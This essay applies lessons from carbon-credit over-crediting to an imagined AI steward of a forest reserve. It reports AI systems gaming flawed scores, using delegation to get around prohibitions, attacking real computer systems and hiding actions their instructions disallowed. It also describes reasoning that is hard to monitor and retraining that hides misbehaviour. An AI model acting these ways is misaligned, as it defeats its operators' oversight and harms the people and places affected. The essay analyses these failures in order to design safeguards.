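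The owner could also tell the steward to ignore leakage, the clearing that moves to the next valley when the reserve is protected. Leakage is a side effect, and Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which used to have the highest level of authority. This may not matter much in practice, since users could already authorise a good deal and other limits on harm still apply. But carbon registries gave developers similar freedom, and many developers deducted nothing for leakage.

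A public agency that wanted to preserve the forest and earned nothing from credits would be in a better position than any carbon market. Neither its AI steward nor its managers would have a financial motive to inflate the score, unless the agency's budget depended on it.

### Finding gaps and using them

Nobody appears to have tested whether companies or AI agents would exploit the same flawed rules more. Companies have some advantages in doing so, since a developer may know the land well, clear trees before the project starts and lobby for more generous rules, while an AI steward can do only what its tools and budget allow.

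The steward's main advantage is cheap searching. Suppose again that possible reference areas lose 70 hectares a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the reserve loses 50:

| Reference areas tested | Typical highest loss (hectares a year) | Credits for the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 120 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 147 | 39,000 |

Only 8,000 of the credits are real in each case. A consultant with a week might test five areas. Testing 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the credits, so a company can exploit much of this flaw without AI. The AI steward's advantage would be greater with a rare but serious flaw, such as a badly drafted clause in one of hundreds of rulebooks, because a consultant might never read that clause.

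An agent that finds a gap may still decline to exploit it. In experiments, the share of agents that exploit an opportunity has ranged from zero to nearly all, depending on model and task. The problem also occurs in real settings. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow.

Companies that don't exaggerate may lose business to companies that do. An honest agent can't go bankrupt, but its operator can replace it with a model that reports higher numbers, just as developers could replace a strict auditor. Kolt notes that AI agents can also create other agents or hire people, and asks whether these helpers should answer only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human in charge. A steward forbidden to choose its own reference area might hire a consultant known for generous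 choices. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec bars models from using delegation to get around a prohibition, but an operator who saw only the consultant's report might not notice the violation.

AI agents will therefore probably find most of the gaps that companies find. Whether they exploit those gaps depends on the choice of model and on what the operator asks for, so there is more room for improvement than in a market full of competing sellers.

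### How soon anyone would notice

Operators could correct an AI steward faster than regulators have corrected carbon credit markets. Researchers started warning about carbon credits 25 years ago, and California has until 2029 to update its forest rulebooks. An operator could change a steward's instructions within a day, retrain it in about a month or switch it off. The new Spec requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

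An operator can also record everything the steward does. Without such a record, researchers could show that the baselines of forest projects were too high, but not whether developers had made honest forecasts or picked favourable evidence. If a steward tested 100 reference areas and submitted the worst, the log would show that it had picked its evidence. For this to work, the steward must be unable to edit the log and somebody must read it.

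A log of the steward's reasoning would be less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kolt describes an older problem that also applies to human agents. People often delegate work because they don't know enough to do it themselves, so they also don't know enough to check it fully.

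Revising a steward's instructions quickly doesn't make the counterfactual easier to observe. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers the cautious strategy of pursuing a proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This avoids the worst results if people can tell when things are getting worse. But some of what they care about may be impossible to measure, the damage may be delayed, and a decline may have a cause other than the proxy, such as a natural disaster. If an operator revises the instructions every week but gets a good comparison with similar forest only every five years, the operator will make about 260 revisions between comparisons and have to base nearly all of them on the score.

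Delay is especially likely when the steward misunderstands what causes what. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, gives the example of removing birds because they eat crops, without realising that they also eat other pests. Manheim expects such mistakes to appear mainly after deployment, because tests usually take place in simple settings where the causes are clear. A penalty for side effects wouldn't help much, since the agent would predict them with the same mistaken model. The argument predates today's agents and includes no measurements, but a steward could make this kind of error in many ways when managing a reserve. Suppose it helps nearby farmers grow more on their existing fields. Clearing falls for three years, and then the higher profits attract new settlers, who clear more forest than before. Until they arrive, the plan would appear to be working in the score,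 the log and the satellite images.

Retraining can also hide a fault without fixing it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to test cases makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. If an operator caught a steward choosing a bad reference area and trained it on hundreds of similar choices, the steward might then choose good reference areas but exaggerate the carbon in each hectare.

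Operators could therefore correct visible gaming much faster than carbon registries did, if they wanted to. They would be no faster at correcting a baseline that was wrong for reasons nobody could see.

### When a proxy is better than nothing

Operators still can't avoid proxies altogether, and trying to would often do harm. Neth explains that people use proxies because what they really care about is too complicated to write down or too expensive to measure. Without any measures, an operator would find it hard to tell a good steward from a useless one.

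A proxy's value depends partly on how good things were before anyone used it. Neth gives a simple example with two features, which could be the condition of a reserve's trees (x) and of its wildlife (y). The operator values them equally, so the total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A steward that cares only about trees will end with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, wherever it starts.

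| Trees and wildlife at the start | Value at the start | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 |

The same proxy slightly improves a badly managed reserve and seriously damages a well-managed one. The best possible result is about 3.32 for each, with a value of 6.64. Measuring wildlife as well could therefore be worth up to 2.4 to the operator. If it cost more, the crude proxy would be the better choice.

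Neth's general condition for harm, Actual Balance, holds when some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present. Under the model's assumptions, pursuing a fixed proxy all the way will then leave things worse than doing nothing. The proof doesn't show how soon that happens, and many stewards would run out of money or time first.

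A steward that counts only trees can do little harm in a forest that loggers are rapidly clearing, but much more in a reserve where villagers already balance timber, hunting and burial grounds. Forest carbon projects also show that credits based on a bad measure can fund useful work. As a group, the projects probably slowed deforestation, even though they claimed several times the reduction they achieved. Much of the harm came when companies used credits with no real reductions behind them to justify their own emissions. A steward with an inflated score could likewise do some good in its forest, as long as nobody relied on the score to permit damage elsewhere.

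### What the argument predicts

People could test the comparison between markets and AI agents by running stewards under different conditions and measuring the results independently. These predictions are in order of support, with the strongest first:

| Prediction | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stewards that can influence their baselines will claim more than those whose baselines an outsider sets | Strong: waste gas plants, forest projects and many tests of agents with flawed scores | Both groups claim similar amounts at similar sites |
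| Whatever the score omits will do worse than it would under a steward whose score includes it | Strong: salmon treatments, land-use simulations and travel bookings | Omitted species and neighbouring valleys do equally well under both |
| Stewards or owners who choose which sites to enrol will favour those in little danger | Strong in markets, indirect for agents | Forest similar to the chosen sites disappears as fast as forest similar to the rejected ones |
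| Explaining the purpose will reduce gaming but won't correct honest errors in baselines | Moderate: Kutasov and colleagues' training experiments, which involved other tasks | Gaming continues at the same rate, or baselines become accurate without better data |
| Retraining on the score alone will raise the score faster than it improves results | Limited: the same experiments and small grid games | Independent measurements improve as fast as the score |
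| Operators who earn money from credits will switch to models that claim more | Limited: developers' choice of lenient auditors | Operators' choices are unrelated to how much a model exaggerates |
| Copies of one model will make the same mistake at many sites | Mostly theoretical | Copies' errors are no more alike than those of separate human managers |

The prediction about safe sites assumes that someone can choose which sites take part. Owners of safe forests flooded the credit market because joining was voluntary. A forest agency that put a steward in every reserve would remove that problem, although each steward could still send its rangers to the easiest places. An agency could test how much self-selection matters by assigning some stewards to reserves at random and letting others pick their own. If the two groups overstated their results equally, self-selection would matter less for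 stewards than it did for sellers of credits.

### One mistake at a thousand sites

Shared mistakes are the clearest way AI could make things worse than they were in credit markets. Neth argues that a faulty proxy does more harm when an AI system pursues it on a planetary scale than when one person does. This is partly because the system makes more decisions, but its errors may also not cancel out.

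Suppose 1,000 reserves each have a baseline error that is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 50 hectares a year. The typical error in the average baseline is:

50 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / 1,000)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two reserves. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error per reserve (hectares a year) | Typical error in total credits |
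|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 million |
| 0.1 | 16 | 6.4 million |
| 1 | 50 | 20 million |

Among a thousand stewards, even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes the total error about ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Human managers' errors would also have some correlation, because managers share rulebooks, maps and training. Californian forest owners all used the same fire ratings, so a single underestimate weakened the whole buffer pool. A thousand copies of one AI steward would share their judgement as well, so they would probably fill any gap in the rulebook in the same way.

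Copies of an AI agent are easier to correct than people, because an operator who finds a mistake at one reserve can fix it at all of them in a day. But the mistake may be harder to notice. When different managers forecast different losses for similar forests, the disagreement is a sign that somebody is wrong. A thousand copies that make the same mistake will agree, so the operator needs at least some forecasts from people or models that don't make that mistake.

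## Better ways to set objectives for AI stewards

An operator can also avoid forecasts by scoring the steward only after seeing what happens to similar forest. Swinfield and colleagues recommend this for forest carbon. A registry would issue credits only after comparing a project with matched controls over the same years.

### Scoring after the fact

In *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference it makes to wait and measure forest loss instead of forecasting it. They used 27 placebo projects, which were areas of tropical forest that resembled REDD+ sites but had no project, so a perfect method would estimate exactly the loss that satellites recorded there. The researchers treated every project as if it had started in 2011 and estimated its losses over the next ten years in four ways. Three were forecasts that used only data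 from before that date. The fourth used the same early data to find matching forest, then measured how much that forest lost over the ten years.

| Source of the estimate | Fit with actual losses (1 is perfect) | Average error (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own past losses | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Past losses in similar forest across the region | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Past losses in forest that had resembled the project ten years earlier | 0.51 | 0.77 |
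| Matched forest, measured afterwards | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The last two methods use the same matching rules, so the improvement between them comes from measuring the right decade. All three forecasts were too low on average, whereas developers' forecasts have nearly always been too high. This suggests that developers' errors aren't due only to the difficulty of forecasting.

Even the best method may not be accurate enough to set the payment for a single forest. It overestimated losses by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. In the invented 10,000-hectare reserve, that would be 30 hectares a year, more than the 20 the project saves. The error would probably be smaller in a forest that faces so little danger, but it could still make up most of a single payment. Swinfield and colleagues suggest buying credits from several projects or issuing fewer credits to allow for uncertainty. A registry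 could also estimate the method's average bias from placebo projects and subtract it.

A project's leakage can also occur in its matched controls. If farmers displaced by the reserve clear 8 hectares of the control forest, the control's losses rise from 70 hectares to 78, and the reserve appears to save 28 hectares when the net saving is only 12.

The main drawback for developers is uncertain income. Registries already wait for measured results inside a project, so credits needn't arrive any later than they do now, but nobody would know in advance how many to expect. Rau and colleagues point to the UK's Woodland Carbon Code, which lets landowners choose between credits based on a forecast and more valuable ones issued after verification. Prices would also have to rise. To earn the same $210,000 from 8,000 credits as from 60,000, the reserve would need $26.25 a credit instead of $3.50.

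An AI steward has no bills to pay, so its operator can fund the rangers in advance and withhold the steward's score. The drawback is slow feedback. The steward would still need monthly satellite alerts to decide where to send patrols, but the operator wouldn't use those alerts to reward or retrain it.

### Verra's new forest rules

Verra has adopted part of this approach. Its VM0048 methodology, released in November 2023, stops developers from setting their own baselines. Independent data firms map the risk of deforestation across a whole country or state, and each project receives a share of the region's expected loss. Because the shares come from a fixed total, the developers in a region can't all claim to be protecting its most threatened forest. Verra manages the process and reassesses baselines every six years instead of ten.

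ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025) makes these credits eligible for the Integrity Council's quality label only if their projects prevent unplanned deforestation, such as clearing by farmers without permits.

The new baselines would cut issuance substantially. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), from the credit-rating firm Calyx Global, applies the new maps to 15 established Brazilian projects. They would receive about 40% fewer credits on average, and a few would lose at least 90%. Projects may still receive too many credits. If a typical older project claimed about four times what it achieved, a 40% cut would leave it claiming about two and a half times as much. This estimate is rough because the fourfold figure comes from different projects.

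Some old weaknesses remain. The regional total is still a forecast based on past losses, so it will be too high wherever deforestation is falling. Swinfield and colleagues warn that regions may be more willing to join when they expect deforestation to fall, and cite cases where losses in regions without projects differed from forecasts by up to 100%. Developers still choose the carbon-per-hectare figures and monitor losses inside their own projects.

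The change has been slow. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reports that late maps held up projects and new credits in 2025. By April 2026, final maps covered Peru and five Brazilian states, and Verra was close to issuing the first credits. Developers could avoid the new maps for one more round by requesting verification early. Of nine projects awaiting verification in Peru and three of the Brazilian states, Calyx Global expected only three to use the maps. Similarly, an operator who announces a stricter score months in advance gives an AI steward the opportunity to be assessed under the old one first.

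Lower baselines could put some projects out of business. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* estimates that at least a third of REDD+ projects weren't reducing deforestation at all. Losing those would be a benefit, but useful projects could also fail if credit prices don't rise.

Other types of forest project already use comparisons made after the fact. Verra (2025) issued 18,326 credits to a project in Central Appalachia under rules that compare managed woodland with continuously monitored plots elsewhere. Verra (2026) approved 230,120 credits for tree planting in Brazil under VM0047, which Rau and colleagues also class as an after-the-fact method. Registries can therefore run such schemes, but these two cases don't show how accurate the credits are.

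### Measuring fuel instead of asking about it

Cookstove projects have often estimated things that somebody could have measured. A simplified version of the calculation is:

credits = stoves × share in use × wood saved per stove × share of wood that won't grow back × emissions per tonne of wood

Suppose a developer assumes that 90% of its stoves are in use, that each saves 2 tonnes of wood a year, and that 90% of this wood would not have grown back. If the true figures are 60%, 1 tonne and 30%, the project receives nine times as many credits as it should, although none of the assumptions looks absurd on its own.

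*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) compared projects' assumptions with published research and found that the projects had received, on average, 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. The largest source of error was the assumed share of wood that won't grow back. Probst and colleagues' estimate that 11% of cookstove credits were real relies heavily on the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

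Gold Standard's rules for metered stoves, which require developers to record fuel use directly, did much better, producing only about 1.5 times as many credits as justified. Surveys depend on people remembering how much they cooked and admitting to a visitor that they don't use the new stove, and a meter avoids both problems. But metered projects often supply different equipment, such as gas or electric stoves, so metering may not explain the whole improvement. A meter on the new stove also can't detect whether the family still cooks on the old fire.

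Good measurements still need a comparison group. In *Health and Climate-Relevant Pollutant Concentrations from a Carbon-Finance Approved Cookstove Intervention in Rural India*, Aung, Jain and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 187 households to receive an efficient stove approved under the CDM or keep their old one. Fuel use fell by roughly half a kilogram a day in both groups, and 40% of the homes with new stoves also kept using traditional ones. A developer who weighed the wood only in homes with new stoves would have measured a real fall and wrongly credited it to the stoves.

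Cookstove credits remain contentious. UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) announced in February that the first credits would go to a cookstove project in Myanmar. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that by October more than 130 campaign groups wanted the UN to suspend them, citing concerns about verification, human rights and environmental integrity.

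If the reserve's steward handed out stoves to reduce woodcutting, its operator could pay someone else to weigh the wood in randomly chosen homes, some with new stoves and some without. This would cost more than a survey and intrude more on the families.

### Funding work without cancelling damage

A buyer can limit the harm from bad credits by making a contribution claim, in which it reports what it funded without subtracting anything from its own emissions.

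Suppose a company emits 60,000 tonnes and buys all the reserve's 60,000 credits, of which 8,000 are real. If it uses them as offsets, it reports net emissions of zero when the true figure is 52,000 tonnes. If it makes a contribution claim, it reports 60,000 tonnes of emissions and a payment of $210,000 for forest protection. It has still paid for 52,000 credits that weren't real, but neither it nor its regulator has relied on them to permit pollution.

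Contribution claims may attract less money, because the purchase doesn't help a company meet an emissions target. They can also make buyers less inclined to choose the cheapest credits. A company that emits 60,000 tonnes and commits $10 for each tonne will spend $600,000 whatever it buys, so it has more reason to ask what the money achieves.

The equivalent for a steward is a rule against using a benefit in one place to justify damage in another. To build a track through five hectares of wetland, the steward must ask permission and justify the track on the track's own merits, without citing the 20 hectares of forest it has saved. Asking will sometimes delay a worthwhile exchange, such as a track that would help fire crews save 100 hectares, but people will decide whether to make it.

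### Limits instead of a quantity to maximise

Credits reward a reduction from a baseline, while a cap limits total harm. Probably the most successful cap is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It limited each country's production and consumption of chemicals such as CFCs to a falling percentage of their 1986 levels. Since 1986 was already over, no factory could raise its country's limit by producing more. By contrast, chemical plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 had an incentive to produce more of it.

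Morris and Peng attribute the treaty's success to its design. Scientific panels reviewed atmospheric data, governments used their findings to tighten the limits, and trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed out. Concentrations of the main ozone-depleting chemicals have since declined. The treaty also had advantages that forest protection lacks, because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

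A cap still needs independent checks. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions of this banned chemical had risen after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The finding came from measurements of the air, which no factory could falsify. CFCs have no significant natural source, so the increase was strong evidence of new human emissions. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Forest loss is harder to interpret because it can also result from drought or lightning.

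An operator could tell the steward to keep losses below 60 hectares a year. The steward would gain nothing from inflating a baseline, because the instruction doesn't use one. But it might stay under the limit in a quiet year without doing anything useful, or exceed it in a dry year despite excellent work. The limit is therefore a poor measure of what the steward achieved, though it works well for deciding when to investigate.

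Another option is to cap the reward. If the score stops rising at 20 hectares saved, the steward gains no more by claiming 70 than by claiming 20. But a steward that has saved only five could still gain by claiming 20. Auditors in Gujarat did something similar when they reported many false readings slightly below the legal limit.

A steward with a bounded target can still take extreme measures to make sure it meets that target. Suppose ordinary patrols give it a 95% chance of success. It could raise the chance to 99% by doubling the patrols and to 99.9% by keeping every villager out of the forest. The operator therefore has to limit the steward's budget and permitted actions as well. Small language models have sometimes overshot their targets even when this lowered their scores, so an operator would also need to test whether the chosen model stops at its target.

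### Carbon and permafrost in one score

An agent may not learn to pursue all its objectives, even if every one counts toward its score. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates northern forests where an agent has to store carbon and keep the permafrost frozen. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon, but their dark branches absorb sunlight in summer. In winter they catch snow that would otherwise insulate the soil, so more cold reaches the ground. The best mix of trees for the permafrost therefore depends on the site.

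Once a year for 50 simulated years, the agent could add or remove up to 100 trees per hectare and choose a share of conifers. Its reward was:

reward = w × carbon score + (1 − w) × permafrost score

The weight w ranged from 0 to 1. In the permafrost score, heat entering the deep soil counted 2.5 times as much as heat leaving it, because thawing is often irreversible.

Agents rewarded only for carbon learned quickly, while those rewarded only for permafrost barely improved. Growing trees give clear feedback every year, but the effects on frozen soil are delayed and noisy. The researchers then trained agents to handle many different weights and sites, and compared them with simple fixed rules:

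| Method | Average combined score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that skipped some training sites | 8.5 |
| A standard reinforcement learning method | 4.7 |
| Fixed rule: aim for 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 |
| A second reinforcement learning method | 1.7 |

Scores varied widely from site to site, so the standard method's small lead over the fixed rule is weak evidence that it works better. The standard method averaged 7.8 for carbon and 1.5 for permafrost. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that the steady carbon signal overpowered the noisy permafrost signal. They also tried two other ways of scoring thaw, which improved the results only slightly.

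They attribute the best method's success to avoiding sites where the two objectives conflicted. That explanation needs more testing, because an untrained network ranked the sites at random and only the cut-off responded to the agent's performance. A steward that must manage the reserve it has also can't skip difficult sites. The simulator is a research tool and isn't ready to guide decisions about real forests.

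The reserve has a similar imbalance if satellites measure tree loss every month but biologists count the rare birds only every three years. Even if the operator weights trees and birds equally, the steward may focus almost entirely on trees. The operator can test for this by training a copy of the steward on the bird score alone. If the copy doesn't learn to help the birds, giving them more weight in a combined score probably won't help either. The operator could then set a minimum number of birds that no gain in forest can override, and have a biologist approve any plan that might affect the birds.

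### Treating the objective as evidence

All these methods still assume that the operator has chosen sensible measures. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that an agent should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It estimates how likely each possible goal is:

P(goal | objective) ∝ P(objective | goal) × P(goal)

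P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the agent read the objective. P(objective | goal) is the chance that a designer with that goal would have written those words:

P(objective | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour, judged by the goal)

A higher β means that the agent expects designers to choose their objectives more reliably.

Suppose the operator wrote "maximise tree cover" while picturing a reserve where every tree is native. In that reserve, the instruction would save 20 hectares, and the only alternative, "maximise clearing", would lose 20. With β at 0.1, an operator who wanted either trees of any kind or native habitat would choose the first instruction 98% of the time, while one who wanted open land would choose it 2% of the time. If the three goals seemed equally likely at first, the steward should now almost rule out open land and still consider the other two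 equally likely.

The steward then discovers that it could plant eucalyptus, a fast-growing foreign tree, on 100 hectares of old meadow:

| Possible goal | Probability | Value of planting eucalyptus | Value of protecting 20 hectares of native forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of any kind | 49.5% | 100 | 20 |
| Native habitat | 49.5% | −100 | 20 |
| Open land | 1% | −100 | −20 |
| Weighted average | | About −1 | About 20 |

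A steward that took the operator's instructions literally would plant the eucalyptus, but one that made this calculation would protect the native forest, because the instructions leave unclear whether plantations count.

A steward that averages over the plausible goals can still favour a gamble. If it thought there was a 70% chance that the operator wanted trees of any kind and a 30% chance that they wanted native habitat, planting eucalyptus would have an average value of 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agents plan for the worst case among the plausible goals. In small simulated worlds, these agents mostly avoided a dangerous type of terrain that the designer hadn't anticipated, while agents that took the objective literally often crossed it.

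The method covers only the goals that someone listed, and a very cautious steward might reject almost any new plan. Asking the operator would often be better. The calculation helps identify which questions to ask, since the steward needs an answer only when plausible goals favour different plans.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the highest-scoring one

An operator can also limit how hard the steward searches. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, describes an agent that starts with a set of plans from a trusted source, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan can then become much more likely than it was in the trusted source:

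chance of choosing a plan ≤ chance that the trusted source proposes it / q

The expected harm also can't exceed the trusted source's expected harm divided by q, even if the score ignores that harm.

Suppose the plans come from experienced reserve managers, and one in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that would destroy 1,000 hectares but earns the plan the highest score. A steward that searches all the plans for the best score will choose a flawed one. A quantiliser with q at 10% picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of plans, so it has only a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one, and the expected loss falls from 1,000 hectares to 10. However, when the score is right, the quantiliser usually misses the best plan.

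Small risks add up if the steward makes many separate choices. After 100 choices with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Applying the method to a whole year's plan avoids this, but the operator then needs a trusted source of such plans.

Quantilisers also do little about ordinary exaggeration. If the steward picks a reference area at random from the worst tenth of those available, the area will lose about 105 hectares a year on average, compared with 120 for the single worst of 100. The reserve would receive about 22,000 credits instead of 28,000, but only 8,000 would be real. Quantilisers protect against rare, extreme errors, and matched controls are still needed for common ones.

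### Giving people standing to object

Someone who spots a bad decision also needs the power to challenge it. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person and created Te Pou Tupua, a two-person office that speaks for it. Morris and Peng describe this as lasting representation because the law gives the guardians a duty to the river and a role in planning and court cases. In 2025, Whanganui's port still received permission to dredge, but the authorities had to consider the river's legal status. Guardians can therefore make a decision-maker hear an objection, but they can't veto the decision.

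In the same year, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons, but it appointed as their guardians serving officials from the same administration that had failed to control the rivers' pollution for decades. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later over doubts about liability, jurisdiction and whether it could work in practice. The comparison suggests that guardians need independence and clear powers, though two cases from different legal systems can't show how much each matters.

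The reserve's operator could appoint two guardians, one chosen by the villages and one for wildlife. Both could read the steward's log and pause a plan while an outside panel reviewed it. If the steward proposed patrolling the burial ground, the village guardian could object before any rangers arrived. This would slow decisions, and the guardians may disagree or come under pressure from the operator. The wildlife guardian would also have to decide whether to defend the rare birds or the feral pigs.

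Morris and Peng propose training AI models on environmental data as well as human preferences, which they call reinforcement learning from Earth feedback. The training would also draw on Indigenous knowledge and databases of products' environmental effects. A model asked to increase a factory's profits would then also report the likely effects on water, carbon and wildlife, and people would choose between the options.

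The proposal is untested, and Morris and Peng acknowledge that the computing problems are unsolved. Better data also wouldn't give the villagers a right to object, so this kind of training couldn't replace guardians.

### Rewriting the reserve's objective

The steward's original objective was to maximise the credits the reserve earns. A better objective would combine several of these methods, because each leaves a problem that another can reduce.

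The objective would also have to cover later losses. Rimba Raya, a forest project in Borneo, has generated more than 33.6 million credits. Badgley (2026) reports in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* that fires that started in August 2026 have burned over a quarter of its area. Severe fires there have accompanied nearly every recent El Niño, the Pacific warming that brings drought to the region. A steward should prepare for such risks even if doing so lowers this year's score.

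| New clause | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the native forest and its wildlife without making the villages worse off. Ask when an instruction seems to conflict with this aim. | Following the words while defeating their purpose | The steward may not notice the conflict |
| Manage the reserve you are given. Assign some patrols at random among comparable zones. | Choosing places that need no help | Some threatened zones get fewer patrols during the test |
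| An outside team will compare losses with matched forest every five years. Do not influence its choice or enter that forest. | Inflated baselines | Hidden differences between forests, and no reward for improvements that spread to the controls |
| Aim to save 20 hectares a year. Saving more earns no extra score. | Pressure to claim ever larger savings | A reason to exaggerate when the real saving is below 20 |
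| Record the food and timber production that the reserve displaces, and help farmers replace it on existing fields. | Clearing that moves next door | Clearing caused by distant markets or new settlers |
| Maintain firebreaks, and subtract later losses from past savings. | Neglecting risks beyond the current year | Fires too large for any local precaution |
| Keep at least 200 rare birds, and stay out of the burial ground. | Sacrificing known values for more trees | Values that nobody thought to list |
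| Do not use savings here to justify damage elsewhere. | Empty credits that permit real harm | Money wasted on work that achieves little |
| Log every option you test. Independent rangers will recheck a random fifth of reported sites. | False reports and selective evidence | Errors in the counterfactual, which no ranger can visit |
| Pause a plan if a guardian objects, until the panel decides. | Ignoring the people and animals affected | Delay, and interests that no guardian represents |

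The order of the clauses matters when they conflict. The steward shouldn't break the rules on birds, the burial ground or damage elsewhere to reach 20 hectares. If farm support means saving 16 hectares inside the reserve instead of 20, the steward should accept the lower score, because much less clearing will move to the next valley. The operator could avoid that conflict by scoring the net saving, but would then need someone other than the steward to estimate leakage.

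Several clauses depend on people other than the steward to choose the matched forest, recheck the sites and pay the guardians. An operator who sells the reserve's credits has a reason to weaken all three, so a central fund should pay for the checks and assign the auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. The operator must also give up the right to sell credits as offsets, because the steward can't control how buyers use them, even if it follows every clause.
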